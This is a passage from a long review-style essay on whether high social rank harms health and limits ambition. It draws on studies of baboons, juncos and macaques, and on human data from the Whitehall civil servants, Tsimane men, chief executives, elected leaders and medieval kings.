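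Even a lasting change in the clock would not prove that a male's whole body had aged. In *Non-Human Primates as a Comprehensive Model for Studying Epigenetic Markers of Aging*, Petrova, Simoroz and colleagues (2026) point out that a methylation site can track age without contributing to ageing, and that most age-related methylation changes differ between tissues. In vervet monkeys, age-related changes in the blood correlated at 0.63 with those in the liver but only 0.14 with those in the outer layer of the brain.

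The epigenetic clock may not show how long an animal has left to live. The strongest reason for doubt is that hardship early in life and weak social bonds, two of the best predictors of an early death among the Amboseli baboons, did not make a baboon look older by the clock.

### Survival by rank and sex

Campos and colleagues studied deaths directly, using records from 1984 to 2018. Their model starts from the risk of death at age *x*, which rises exponentially, and multiplies it by a term for the animal's social position:

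*h*(*x*) = *ae*^(*bx*) × *e*^(*κw*)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the risk of death rises with age, *w* is how far the animal's rank is above or below the average for its age and sex, in standard deviations, and *κ* is the strength of rank's effect. The full model also includes terms for social bonds. In males, each one-standard-deviation increase in rank raised the risk of death by about 13%. A male with a 10% chance of dying in a given year would have about an 11.3% chance if he ranked one standard deviation higher. In females, rank had no effect on survival.

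The evidence for males is only suggestive, because the 95% credible interval included the possibility of no effect. The study may also understate the danger of high rank. It averaged each male's rank over a year, so if an alpha lost his position and died some months later, his death would be partly attributed to low rank. It also used proportional rank, although Levy and colleagues found that ordinal rank usually predicts male traits better at Amboseli.

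The survival and ageing studies measured rank differently, so one can't be taken as confirming the other. In the survival study, Campos and colleagues compared each male's rank with that of other males his age. In the ageing study, a male's rank relative to his age made no difference once the researchers had accounted for his actual rank.

High rank also had a smaller effect than friendship. Each standard deviation increase in the strength of a male's grooming bonds with females was associated with a 28% lower risk of death. The model multiplies the two effects, so a male one standard deviation above average in both rank and bond strength has a risk about 19% below average (1.13 × 0.72 = 0.81). Neither effect is certain to be causal, because a healthy male may find it easier to rise in rank, keep friends and stay alive.

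### Offspring gained and years lost

A male baboon whose yearly risk of death is 13% higher would have to sire 13% more offspring a year to make up for it. This rough calculation assumes that his yearly risk of death and yearly number of offspring both stay constant, so that his expected lifetime offspring are the yearly number divided by the risk. On the same assumption, spending all of adulthood at the rank that carries this added risk would shorten a typical adult lifespan of 7.9 years by about 11 months. The loss would be smaller in practice, because a baboon's risk of death rises with age.

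High-ranking male baboons probably gain more than 13% in reproduction. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* reports that higher-ranking males sire more offspring, and at Amboseli rank is the best single predictor of a male's success in mating and fatherhood. But Campos and colleagues warn against assuming that a long life matters little to males. Half of the males who reach adulthood at Amboseli die between the ages of 8 and 13, their best years for reproduction. If the extra deaths from high rank fall in those years, a male needs to gain more than 13% to make up for them.

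The balance of benefits and costs is clearer for female baboons. High-ranking females resume their reproductive cycles sooner after giving birth, and their lives are not detectably shorter.

The gain also varies between species. In chimpanzees, high-ranking males generally sire more than their share, but Muehlenbein and Watts describe their advantage as only moderate in communities with more than a few adult males. An alpha capuchin sires about 80 to 100% of the infants born while he holds his position, so subordinates have much more to gain from a takeover. Whether a takeover is worth the danger depends largely on how long the winner keeps his position. Chapoy and colleagues give tenures of a few weeks to 18 years, and a male deposed after a few weeks may have fought once to win the position and again to keep it without fathering an infant.

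## Whether people in high positions pay the same costs

High rank may shorten a male baboon's life by some months, but in many kinds of human society, health generally improves with every step up the social ladder. Researchers call this the social gradient in health. At first sight, the gradient is hard to explain if high rank harms the body.

### The Whitehall studies

The best-known evidence for the gradient comes from the Whitehall studies, in which Michael Marmot and other researchers have followed British civil servants since the late 1960s. They found that men in lower grades died at higher rates than men in higher ones. The second study began in 1985 and, according to *Detection of Outliers Due to Participants’ Non-Adherence to Protocol*, recruited 10,308 London office staff aged 35 to 55. All had white-collar jobs, though salaries at the top were more than ten times those at the bottom.

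A person's grade still predicts their health after they leave the civil service. For this reason, *Retirement and Socioeconomic Differences in Diurnal Cortisol*, which uses data from the second study, classes people who moved to other employers by their last civil service grade. Because grade remains predictive, deferring to the same superiors every day can't be the whole cause of the gradient, unless it does lasting damage.

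Civil service grade also differs from dominance rank. The University of Washington's *What social stress in monkeys can tell us about human health* (2018) notes that low status brings an animal more harassment and fewer allies, while in people it often goes with problems with income, employment and relationships. Senior officials have more money and authority than junior ones, and either could protect their health. Illness may also hold back a career. Studying people whose promotion depended partly on luck could separate these effects, but *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes such evidence as limited and mixed.

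Even if rank explained the whole gradient, the top position could still be harmful. The retirement study sorts people into high, middle and low grades, so it groups the head of a department with many officials who have easier jobs. A comparison of high- and low-ranking male baboons would likewise hide any difference between alphas and other high-ranking males.

### Leaders' cortisol and their sense of control

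In *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress*, Sherman, Lee and colleagues (2012) looked for stress in leaders. They recruited government officials and military officers from an executive course at Harvard, along with Boston-area residents, and counted anyone who managed other people as a leader. Each participant filled in an anxiety questionnaire and gave a saliva sample at about 3:30 p.m.

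On average, the 148 leaders' cortisol levels were 0.54 standard deviations lower than those of the 65 non-leaders. If cortisol levels follow a bell curve, the average leader had a lower level than roughly 70% of non-leaders. Leaders also reported less anxiety. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age, education, income and mood.

In a second study, Sherman and colleagues compared 88 leaders with one another, 75 of whom gave usable saliva samples. They scored each leader on how many subordinates they had, how many people they managed directly and how much authority they held. Leaders with higher scores had lower cortisol and less anxiety. They also reported a greater sense of control, which the researchers proposed as the explanation.

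Sense of control explains the link between rank and anxiety much better than the link between rank and cortisol. A leader one standard deviation higher in rank scored 0.36 higher on sense of control, and each standard deviation of control went with 0.61 less anxiety. Multiplying the two gives 0.22, almost all of the 0.23 by which anxiety fell with rank. For cortisol, the same calculation gives 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.07, a fifth of the total of 0.36, and the link between control and cortisol was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.09). The control questionnaire included statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". Agreeing with that is close to saying that one has high rank, so some of the association between rank and control may come from measuring the same thing twice.

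Selection could produce all these results without leadership reducing anyone's stress, as Sherman and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a firm might have 50 calm employees with cortisol levels of 8 units and 50 anxious employees with levels of 12. Promotion changes nobody's level, but calm people do better in interviews, so 30 of the 40 managers are calm. The managers then average 9 units and everyone else averages 10.7. If each further promotion also favours calm people, cortisol will fall steadily with rank, as it did in the second study. Employers may also select for health. Borgschulte and colleagues cite research showing that Scandinavian company boards consider health when appointing or retaining chief executives.

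The sample also left out the leaders most likely to be under strain. An organisation in turmoil is unlikely to send its managers on a course. The Harvard Gazette (2012) reports that Sherman and his colleague Jennifer Lerner expected leaders in "contested hierarchies" to have higher stress. Time in the job made no difference to the results, but managers can hold a job for years without being secure in it.

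Leaders did lose sleep. They slept 37 minutes less than non-leaders the night before the test (about 6.8 hours versus 7.5), and the median leader woke at 6:00, compared with 7:30 for the median non-leader. Sleep duration was unrelated to cortisol, so a study that measured only cortisol would have missed this difference. People who woke earlier did have less cortisol, but leaders still had less than non-leaders after the researchers controlled for waking time. The leaders' short nights resemble those of dominant baboons and chimpanzees, though alarm clocks are a more likely cause than rivals sleeping nearby.

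### Influence without authority among the Tsimane

Leaders in Boston have salaries, job titles and the power to dismiss people. The Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian lowlands, have very little of any of these. No Tsimane man can give another orders. Villages settle their affairs by discussion, and the men who have more influence in these discussions have it mostly through prestige.

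von Rueden, Trumble and colleagues (2014), in *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers*, measured this influence in 199 men from four villages. They showed photographs of the men to their neighbours and asked whose voice carried the most weight in community debates. Men whom their neighbours ranked highly also spoke more often at meetings (*r* = 0.53). Physicians examined the men, and the researchers measured cortisol in the first urine of the morning.

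Among the 103 men with complete data, the most influential quarter had cortisol levels 0.51 standard deviations below those of the least influential quarter, after adjustment for age, build and income. This difference is about as large as the one between leaders and non-leaders in Boston. Adjusting for the number of men each man shared food and work with reduced the association by about a third, so support from others may explain part of it. Influential men had more conflicts than other men, so a lack of conflict does not explain their lower cortisol.

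By contrast, men who earned more from wage labour and selling crops had higher cortisol, even though they also tended to be more influential. von Rueden and colleagues suggest that these men may have begun to compare themselves with townspeople whose possessions they could not afford. If so, a man can feel that his status has dropped even as he gains influence in his village.

The evidence on illness is weaker. Each additional standard deviation of influence was associated with 27% lower odds of a respiratory infection, but influence had no significant relationship with the other eight health measures in the full sample, including parasites, skin infections and blood pressure. If influence affected none of the nine measures and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37). Among men over 40, influence was associated with lower blood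 pressure, although hypertension was rare.

The researchers measured influence twice in one village, four years apart. Change in influence did not predict change in cortisol overall. However, among the 19 men who had lost influence and had cortisol data, those who lost most had the highest cortisol afterwards. Losing influence may be the human equivalent of a fall in rank, but illness or a shortage of food could both raise a man's cortisol and reduce his influence. The study had only one to four urine samples per man, compared with hundreds per male at Kanyawara.

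Evidence from other small societies is mixed. von Rueden and colleagues cite work on the Caribbean island of Dominica in which men with worse reputations had higher cortisol. But *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports no such relationship in a Tanzanian people who live largely by foraging. *Do wealth and inequality associate with health in a small-scale subsistence society?*, which later reviewed the Tsimane evidence, stresses that many of the results there were null. The benefit of influence may depend on how much help a society gives its influential men when they need it.

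### Assigning high status by experiment

Low resting cortisol doesn't guarantee a small response to a threat. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* reviews experiments with a standard laboratory stressor in which people perform in front of an unsympathetic panel. Students who considered themselves high in status showed the usual rise in cortisol, while those who considered themselves low in status showed a smaller rise. Army recruits whose status was rated by their fellow recruits showed the same pattern. Sapolsky's low-ranking baboons also had weak responses, along with high resting levels.

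In those experiments people already had their status when they arrived, so their personalities could explain the difference. Knight and Mehta (2016, *Hierarchy stability moderates the effect of status on stress and performance*) ruled out that explanation by assigning status at random, making each of 118 participants either a manager or a builder for a joint task. Every participant then did a mock job interview. Some believed that their roles were fixed, while others believed that they could gain or lose the manager's role through their performance in the interview.

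When roles were fixed, managers had smaller cortisol responses than builders and performed better. When roles could change, managers had larger responses and performed no better. High status therefore reduced or increased stress depending on whether the manager could lose the position. Sapolsky's early work predicted this interaction between rank and stability, but the Amboseli study did not find it.

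Random assignment makes this the best human evidence that instability changes the effect of rank. But the managers held their position for only minutes, over strangers, with almost nothing at stake outside the laboratory. The 118 participants were split among four conditions, with about 30 in each, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. A brief rise in cortisol is also harmless, and the experiment cannot show the effects of defending a real position for ten years.

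A separate experiment supports the result with a different measure. *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* used readings from the heart and blood vessels to distinguish threat (feeling that a task exceeds one's resources) from challenge (feeling equal to it). Instability pushed powerful people towards threat and powerless people towards challenge. McCowan and colleagues proposed the same asymmetry for male macaques with uncertain ranks.

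### Chief executives

Borgschulte and colleagues tested whether years of such pressure shorten life by studying 1,900 chief executives of large American companies. The executives appeared in surveys from 1975 to 1991, and the researchers traced deaths up to October 2017, when two-thirds of the executives had died. They compared executives with one another, using two events that changed how hard the job was, because comparing executives with poorer people would have confused the effects of the job with those of money.

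An industry crisis makes an executive's job harder. The researchers counted an industry as in distress if the median company's shares lost at least 30% over two years. About 40% of the executives experienced this while in office, and at any given age they had a 15% higher risk of death than the others. Because the risk of death rises steeply with age, theirs was about the same as that of an executive 1.1 years older, which the researchers describe as a loss of 1.1 years of life. For comparison, they cite an estimate that people who smoke until the age of 30 lose roughly one year.

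The job became easier when 33 American states passed laws between 1985 and 1997 against hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Each law covered companies registered in that state, wherever they operated, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the local economy. They limited this analysis to 1,605 executives appointed before the laws, since the laws might have attracted less resilient people to the job. Each year under protection lowered the risk of death by about 4%, which gave the average protected executive two more years of life.

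Borgschulte and colleagues collected 3,002 dated photographs of 453 people who led large companies in 2006, and used a neural network to estimate how old they looked in each one. They then compared how much the gap between apparent and actual age widened after the 2008 financial crisis for executives in industries that the crisis hit hard and for those in other industries. Executives in the hard-hit industries came to look about one year older than the rest.

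One of them was James Donald, whom Starbucks dismissed in January 2008 after its share price fell by more than 40%. The software estimated that he had aged 7 years between two pictures taken 4.4 years apart. He is smiling in the first but not in the second, which illustrates a problem with the method, since newspapers may choose grimmer pictures of executives whose companies are failing. The researchers scored every picture for smiles, lighting, pose and ten other features, and the effect remained after they adjusted for these.

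The three methods give results in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. The estimates still depend on the analysis. In a 2021 working paper, Borgschulte and colleagues had put the loss from an industry crisis at 1.5 years rather than 1.1. Some economists also doubt that the laws reduced hostile takeovers. If they are right, executives may have benefited mainly from feeling safer.

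The main limitation is that every comparison is between chief executives. The results show that a hard period at the top is worse for health than an easy one, but not that being chief executive is worse than being a deputy or a clerk. Among the executives who had died, the median age at death was 82. This kind of loss also isn't limited to people of high rank. Borgschulte and colleagues cite a study of male workers in the 1970s and 1980s in which losing a job at 40 shortened life by 1 to 1.5 years, about as much as an industry crisis did for the executives.

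### Heads of government

Elections let researchers compare people who won high office with people who nearly did. Olenski, Abola and Jena (2015), in *Do heads of government age more quickly?*, compared 279 elected leaders from 17 countries with 261 runners-up who never held the office, in elections from 1722 to 2015. The two groups should be similar in wealth and ambition, so a difference in survival might come from the office itself.

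Among the 380 candidates who had died, winners lived an average of 13.4 years after their last election and runners-up 17.8, but the winners were also nearly four years older at that election. After adjusting for the life expectancy of people of the same age and sex, Olenski and colleagues estimated that winners lived 2.7 fewer years than runners-up (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.8). A second analysis, which included candidates who were still alive, found a 23% higher risk of death in winners, but the confidence interval ranged from no difference to a 52% higher risk.

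Counting from the last election is a more serious weakness than the wide interval. Robert Walpole won the British election of 1722 and kept running until 1741, when he was 65. He lived three years after that last election, while a man of his age could expect to live 11. If the count had started in 1722, he would have lived more than 20 years after his election. His opponent in 1722, William Wyndham, was 34 and never ran again, so his count began while he was young. Adjusting for age removes much of this difference, but not all. A sitting leader may run again in poor health, while a sick challenger would not run, and Olenski and colleagues acknowledge that this could make office look more dangerous than it is.

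Class could also bias the comparison. Many early leaders of Britain's Labour Party came from mining or farming families, while their Conservative opponents were often aristocrats. The study would not detect any harm that years of campaigning did equally to winners and losers.

Earlier work found no difference in survival between American presidents and other men of the same age. Olenski and colleagues point out that presidents are rich and rich men usually outlive others, so the office may still harm their health. Borgschulte and colleagues, however, cite studies suggesting that winning an election or a Nobel prize may protect health. These findings are compatible if a seat in parliament brings honour with moderate demands and leading a country brings much heavier ones. Pacific Standard's *Today's Health Tip*, drawing on a separate study of about 5,000 British parliamentarians, similarly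 advises politicians who want a long life to stay in the legislature.

### The killing of kings

For much of European history, monarchs faced a far more direct danger from their rank. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) examined the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. Accidents, battles and killings accounted for 22% of the deaths, and murder alone for 15%. Monarchs were murdered at a rate of about 1,000 per 100,000 years of rule, or 1% a year. At a constant 1%, a king who would otherwise have reigned for 20 years had an 18% chance of being murdered first (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18).

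The murder rate of kings was seven times the rate of violent death among Germans in the early twentieth century, a period of wars and massacres. Baten, Keywood and Wamser, who have assembled newer data on killings of European rulers from 500 to 1900, cite a German rate of about 144 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

Killers most often wanted the throne. The University of Cambridge, where Eisner worked, gives the example of Pedro I of Castile, whose half-brother Enrique killed him and became king. Kings like Pedro were in danger because others wanted their position, much as rivals have reason to attack a capuchin alpha male because he fathers nearly all of his group's young. The next most common motive was a neighbouring ruler's wish to take territory or complete a victory, followed by personal revenge.

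Eisner's figures have no comparison group. A duke who never sought the crown might also have died in battle or been killed by a cousin, so some of the danger came from being a noble rather than from being a ruler. Baten and colleagues treat the killing of rulers as an indicator of violence among elites generally. Medieval causes of death are also uncertain, since a sudden illness could start a rumour of poison, and a murderer could claim that the victim had died of illness.

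Murders and battle deaths among rulers also fell markedly between the early Middle Ages and 1800. In *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers rulers from 1354 to the twentieth century, 91 of 673 (13.5%) died unnatural deaths. This is well below Eisner's 22%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later study left out 190 rulers who died before the age of 40, many of whom may have died violently.

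### Why the human pattern differs

Most people in high positions today don't have to fight physically to win or keep them. A prime minister who loses an election leaves without a fight, and if someone refuses to accept the result, police officers and soldiers risk injury. Leaders can also delegate ordinary work, whereas an alpha baboon has to guard a female himself. In Sherman's study, leaders with many subordinates in total had a stronger sense of control, but those who personally managed many people did not.

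High-ranking people can reduce the remaining harm by buying better food and health care, and a chief executive who loses the job is unlikely to become poor. These advantages can outweigh the harm the position does, leaving the holder no less healthy overall. They may be the main reason why the social gradient and the executives' lost years can both be real. Money probably cannot offset the harm indefinitely, since Borgschulte and colleagues note that extra income makes little difference to health among people who are already wealthy.

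People also belong to several hierarchies at once. In *Physiological benefits of leadership*, Bownds (2012) summarises Sapolsky's point that a person with a lowly job may be a respected leader at church, and that people usually care most about the hierarchy in which they rank highest. Someone who loses one position can therefore fall back on another, while a deposed alpha would have to join a new group to do so. Having several ranks also makes a person's status hard to measure, because a study that records only jobs may class people as low-ranking when they don't feel that they are.

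### Bodily harm and worry about loss

The costs that remain in humans have two sources. Some come directly from the position, as when an assassin kills a king or a manager gets up at six after too little sleep. Others come from the thought of losing the position. In Knight and Mehta's experiment, managers did the same work whether or not their roles could change. Only the prospect of demotion differed, and it raised their cortisol.

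The cause of the chief executives' shorter lives is harder to identify, because an industry crisis brings longer hours and painful decisions as well as fear of dismissal. The evidence on takeover protection comes closer to isolating the effect of that fear, because these executives were rich enough to have little to lose except their position and its standing. But protected executives also closed fewer plants and bargained less hard over wages, so they may have lived longer partly because they worked less. The study of heads of government can't separate the effects of workload from those of fear of losing office at all.

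Worry about losing rank harms the body through hormones, blood pressure and sleep. It can also change how a person behaves, sometimes in ways that harm others. *All Eyes on the New, but Who Hears the Old?*, a study of employees who feel that newcomers threaten their standing, cites research in which such people became more helpful or more ethical, and other research in which they abused subordinates or sabotaged colleagues.

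## When a cost limits the pursuit of rank

A cost of high rank limits the pursuit of rank only if the person would otherwise seek higher rank or hold it for longer. A cost can also have the opposite effect, since people who fear losing their position may work harder to keep it. Alpha baboons are short of energy, have raised glucocorticoids and have an epigenetic age above their actual age, but these costs do not seem to deter them much. Campos and colleagues describe intense competition for high rank among males at Amboseli.

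Some of these costs, such as changes in the chemical tags on his DNA, cannot discourage a male because he cannot notice them. Hunger can, because a hungry alpha may leave a female to eat. He still competes, but less than he would if well fed. So the fact that alphas keep competing shows only that the costs do not stop them altogether. To find out whether a cost limits a male, researchers have to compare how hard he competes when he bears it and when he does not.

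A cost can restrain an agent in four ways:

- **Selection:** If males with a very strong status drive tended to die before leaving many offspring, later generations inherited a weaker drive.
- **Feedback:** Fatigue, pain, fear or hunger weakens an animal's striving while it lasts.
- **Removal:** Exhaustion or injury kills or disables the holder, however much he wants to stay.
- **Foresight:** An agent expects the cost and declines the position before paying it.

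### Selection

Natural selection favours a drive that increases the number of offspring, even if it shortens life. As in the earlier estimate for male baboons, a male's expected lifetime offspring are his yearly number of offspring divided by his yearly risk of death, if both stay constant. A stronger drive therefore spreads as long as it raises his yearly offspring by a larger proportion than it raises his risk of death. The figures in this table are invented.

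| Status drive | Offspring a year | Yearly risk of death | Expected years as an adult | Lifetime offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 10% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 12% | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Strong | 0.66 | 15% | 6.7 | 4.4 |

The medium drive for rank spreads and the weak one becomes rarer, even though the medium drive shortens a male's life by 1.7 years. The strong drive does not spread, because the extra fights add a lot of danger and few offspring.

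Suppose that the risk of death falls to 5% for every male, whatever his drive. Lifetime offspring become 8, 12 and 13.2, so the strong drive does best. But a male born with a medium drive keeps it, because his inheritance does not change with his surroundings. The average drive would rise only over generations, as males with strong drives left more offspring. Until then, many males would still compete as cautiously as they did when the risk was higher.

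To show that selection has limited a status drive, researchers would need to find that differences in the drive are inherited and that animals with unusually strong drives leave fewer offspring because high rank harms them. The nearest evidence comes from dark-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, and concerns testosterone rather than the drive itself. In *Physiological Effects on Demography*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006) studied males with experimentally raised testosterone over nine breeding seasons. These males survived less well than untreated males but sired more offspring with other males' mates, and their overall fitness (their contribution to later generations) was higher.

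This supports the claim that a trait can shorten life and still spread. It also raises the question of why juncos do not naturally have more testosterone. Reed and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is the effect on the males' families. Treated males had smaller offspring, which were less likely to survive after leaving the nest, and young treated males attracted older females but reproduced poorly. *Testosterone Affects Neural Gene Expression Differently in Male and Female Juncos* adds that extra testosterone lowers females' fitness. If a male passed the trait to his daughters, their lower fitness could offset his sons' gains. If these explanations are right, harm to relatives and mates limits testosterone more than harm to the male's own body does.

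Male juncos differ naturally in how much testosterone they produce. Jawor, in *Natural Selection on Testosterone Production in a Wild Songbird Population*, reports on males given a standard injection of a hormone that triggers testosterone release. Males whose testosterone rose slightly more than average survived best and had the most offspring. Selection therefore favoured an intermediate level, as it would for a drive with disadvantages at both extremes. But the best level for survival was almost the same as the best level for reproduction, so there was no sign of males trading years of life for offspring.

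Testosterone is also an imperfect measure of how hard an animal strives for rank. *Lean muscle mass, not aggression, mediates a link between dominance rank* (2023) found that male chimpanzees at Ngogo with more testosterone tended to rank higher and have more muscle, but were not more aggressive.

### Feedback

To show feedback, researchers would have to make an animal hungrier, more tired or more frightened without changing its chances of winning, and find that it competed less. Most of the human research has instead looked at cortisol because of the dual-hormone hypothesis, which holds that testosterone predicts status-seeking only in people whose cortisol is low.

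In *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance* (2010), Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs proposed that testosterone's effect on dominance depends on cortisol. In their study of leadership in men and women, people with more testosterone were more dominant if their cortisol was low, but testosterone made no difference if their cortisol was high. In their study of men in a competition, high cortisol reversed the effect, and men with more testosterone were less dominant. These effects were especially likely after a defeat. The University of Texas at Austin's *Stress Hormone Blocks Testosterone's Effects, Study Shows* (2010) attributes this to rising cortisol, which prepares the body to escape danger rather than to respond to testosterone.

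Researchers test the hypothesis with an equation of this kind:

status-seeking = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*TC*

*T* and *C* are a person's testosterone and cortisol, in standard deviations above or below the average. One extra standard deviation of testosterone changes status-seeking by *b*₁ + *b*₃*C*, and the hypothesis predicts that *b*₃ is negative. With invented values of 0.2 for *b*₁ and −0.2 for *b*₃, that extra testosterone raises status-seeking by 0.4 when cortisol is one standard deviation below average, has no effect when cortisol is one standard deviation above average, and lowers status-seeking when cortisol is higher still.

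Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis*, combined 33 studies with 8,538 participants. The interaction between testosterone and cortisol was in the predicted direction but very small (*r* = −0.061, *p* = 0.026), accounting for about 0.4% of the variation in behaviour. It seemed larger in men than in women, and larger for direct measures of status than for outcomes such as aggression and risk-taking, though this second difference was not statistically significant.

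Even this small effect may be exaggerated. Dekkers and colleagues found signs that null results had gone unpublished and that flexible analysis had made some results look more significant than they were. The individual studies were also too small. They averaged about 260 participants, but a study needs about 2,100 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.061. Niazi's (2026) review in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes the interaction as "not securely established".

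Experiments that change hormone levels test cause and effect better than correlations do. *The causal effect of testosterone on men's competitive behavior* reports that when researchers altered the testosterone of 115 men before a mathematics competition, the effect on competing depended on the men's usual cortisol level and on signs of their opponent's status. But the researchers measured cortisol without changing it, so something else about the men with high cortisol could explain the difference. *Gonadal hormones and impulsivity facets* cites an experiment that raised cortisol, after which men took more risks and women did not. Taking risks is not the same as seeking status, but a hormone that restrained competition would be expected to make men take fewer risks.

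Alpha baboons also fit the hypothesis poorly. They have high levels of both testosterone and glucocorticoids, a combination that should weaken the link between testosterone and competition, yet they keep guarding females and defending their rank. Their glucocorticoid levels may not be high enough to interfere, since they are only slightly above those of other males.

Giving up can be observed more directly after a defeat. In *The Social Endocrinology of Dominance*, Mehta, Jones and Josephs had women compete in a laboratory and then choose whether to repeat the task. Women with high testosterone chose to repeat it if they had won and to avoid it if they had lost, but the result made no difference to the choices of women with low testosterone. The losers who avoided the task may have felt too bad to continue, which would be feedback, or they may equally have expected to lose again, which would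 be foresight.

Hunger might restrain animals before they incur much measurable energetic cost. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues found no energetic cost of mate-guarding in long-tailed macaques, but alphas of this species do not always guard a fertile female, even when she is the only one. An alpha may stop to eat before he runs short of energy, which would prevent the cost that researchers are looking for. The researchers discuss another explanation, that an alpha with complete control over mating concedes some chances to other males. Giving some alphas extra food would help to distinguish these explanations, because well-fed alphas should guard more if hunger is what stops them.

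### Removal

Showing that the costs of rank remove alphas from their positions would require a record of how alphas lose those positions and a comparison of their rates of death and serious injury with those of similar lower-ranking males. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Succession Dominates Alpha Male Replacement in Despotic Rhesus Monkeys*, provide only the record. They documented 11 new alphas in groups of wild rhesus macaques that people feed in the Taihang Mountains of China. Eight took over after the previous alpha had died or gone, two became alphas of new groups when a group split, and only one displaced a sitting alpha.

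Of the eight alphas lost, one fell ill and died at about age 11, one left with several females and young, and six disappeared. Xu and colleagues suggest that chronic stress may damage alphas' health. Old age may also explain some of the losses, since three of the six alphas whose ages they could estimate were about 18 or older. Without death rates for other males, the study cannot show that high rank shortened any alpha's tenure.

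Alpha tenures have also shortened, from an average of more than 7.5 years before 2017 to 2.6 years since, although these averages come from only four and five males respectively. The researchers attribute the change to visitors who now scatter food throughout the day, so the macaques gather less often, which may make the hierarchy less stable. If so, something other than the bodily cost of rank now limits how long a male stays alpha.

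Removal limits how long one male stays alpha, but it doesn't make the others want the position less. In eight of the 11 cases, the new alpha had ranked second or third.

### Foresight

To test whether foreseeing the dangers of a high position deters people from seeking it, researchers would give similar candidates different information about those dangers and count how many still wanted the position. Studies of people who sought or held high office cannot test this, because they leave out those who considered the career and decided against it. The chief executives whose deaths Borgschulte and colleagues traced had all taken the job, and the politicians in the study of heads of government had all stood for election.

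Animals hold back too, but not necessarily because they foresee harm. Chapoy and colleagues note that many species have evolved signals of fighting ability, which reduce the risks of competing for rank. A male who retreats from a rival with an impressive signal may have inherited the tendency or lost to such a male before, and he need not imagine being wounded. It is also unclear whether foresight explains why the Taï chimpanzees fought less when ranks were unstable, or why the one rhesus alpha whom a rival displaced in the Taihang Mountains gave way to threats, without any chasing or biting. He was about 29 and stayed in the group for another four years.

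People who want higher rank can also hold back because caution helps them get it. In Japanese university sports teams, members rise only by seniority, so a junior who confronts his seniors has little to gain and may harm his prospects. *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases* tested such players with a game in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. In the first round of research, juniors with more testosterone gave way more readily to senior opponents, as one would expect if they were holding back in order to rise. The second round did not repeat this result. Even if it had, it would not have shown that the players wanted less status, only that they were careful in how they sought it.

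*The interaction between cortisol and testosterone predicts leadership*, a study of small African mammals called rock hyraxes, describes the evolutionary argument that individuals with much to lose should take fewer risks than those with little. A secure alpha who therefore avoids unnecessary fights may keep his position longer. Foresight limits the pursuit of rank only when the agent decides that the rank itself is not worth having.

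### Three test cases

Three imagined cases show how far the four ways can come apart.

| Case | Selection | Feedback | Removal | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baboon whose stress hormones are harmlessly cleared | Still works | Mostly still works | Still works, except for damage from the hormones | As limited as in any baboon |
| A ruler with guards and doctors | Still works | Mostly still works | Much weaker | Still works, but with less danger to foresee |
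| A person who feels neither fear nor fatigue | Still works, but restrains less | Only pain and hunger remain | Still works, perhaps sooner | Still works, perhaps less well |

If the baboon's glucocorticoids rose normally in a fight and his body then cleared them before they did lasting damage, he would avoid the most commonly measured cost of high rank. The mice that Milewski and colleagues regrouped came close to this, with only a brief hormone surge. The baboon would still go hungry while following a female, get wounded and have the drive he was born with. He would lose only whatever feedback lasting high glucocorticoids supply, which the human evidence suggests is slight. He would probably compete about as hard as before and might live longer.

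The strength of a ruler's drive for rank evolved when nobody had guards or doctors, and their protection doesn't change it. The ruler still feels tired and afraid, although guards may keep frightening people away and doctors can relieve pain. The main change is that wounds and illness are less likely to end the reign, which gives a ruler who knows this less reason to refuse the throne or give it up. The ruler can still lose the throne, since doctors cannot prevent old age and guards may not stop a relative who wants to take over.

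The person without fear or fatigue also has an inherited drive for rank, but that drive evolved in people who felt both. Selection acted on the drive and these feelings together, so a drive that was moderate in someone who got tired and afraid could be excessive in someone who didn't. The same could be true of an artificial agent given only the drive. A person who doesn't feel fatigue still needs sleep, and could collapse sooner because they don't notice the need.

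Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare condition, can destroy the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, on both sides of the brain. According to *The Amygdala and Politics*, a patient with the disease known as S.M. has a profound absence of fear but largely normal happiness and anger. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* describes another woman with the disease, who never managed to keep a job, and an experiment in which high-ranking monkeys lost their rank and became extremely submissive after surgeons damaged their amygdalas. These cases suggest that fear is not the main limit on ambition. If it were, such damage should make people and animals pursue rank more successfully, or at least more persistently.

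Fear may help an animal hold its rank by drawing attention to threats. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, asked people to find a face in a crowd of other faces. Sixteen healthy people found angry faces faster than happy ones, but two patients with amygdala damage showed the reverse. An alpha with the same difficulty might notice a rival's threat too late to respond.

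However, the damage affects more than fear, so we cannot infer from it what removing fear alone would do. *Understanding Emotions* links the amygdala to recognising guilt and to loss aversion, which means avoiding actions that might lead to a loss. A patient might therefore know that a position is dangerous and still give the danger too little weight. These patients may also still feel some fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that S.M. shows a normal range of emotion in company, and that two-week-old monkeys with amygdala damage grimaced and screamed more than undamaged ones when they met other monkeys.

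## The cost of defending a position against rivals

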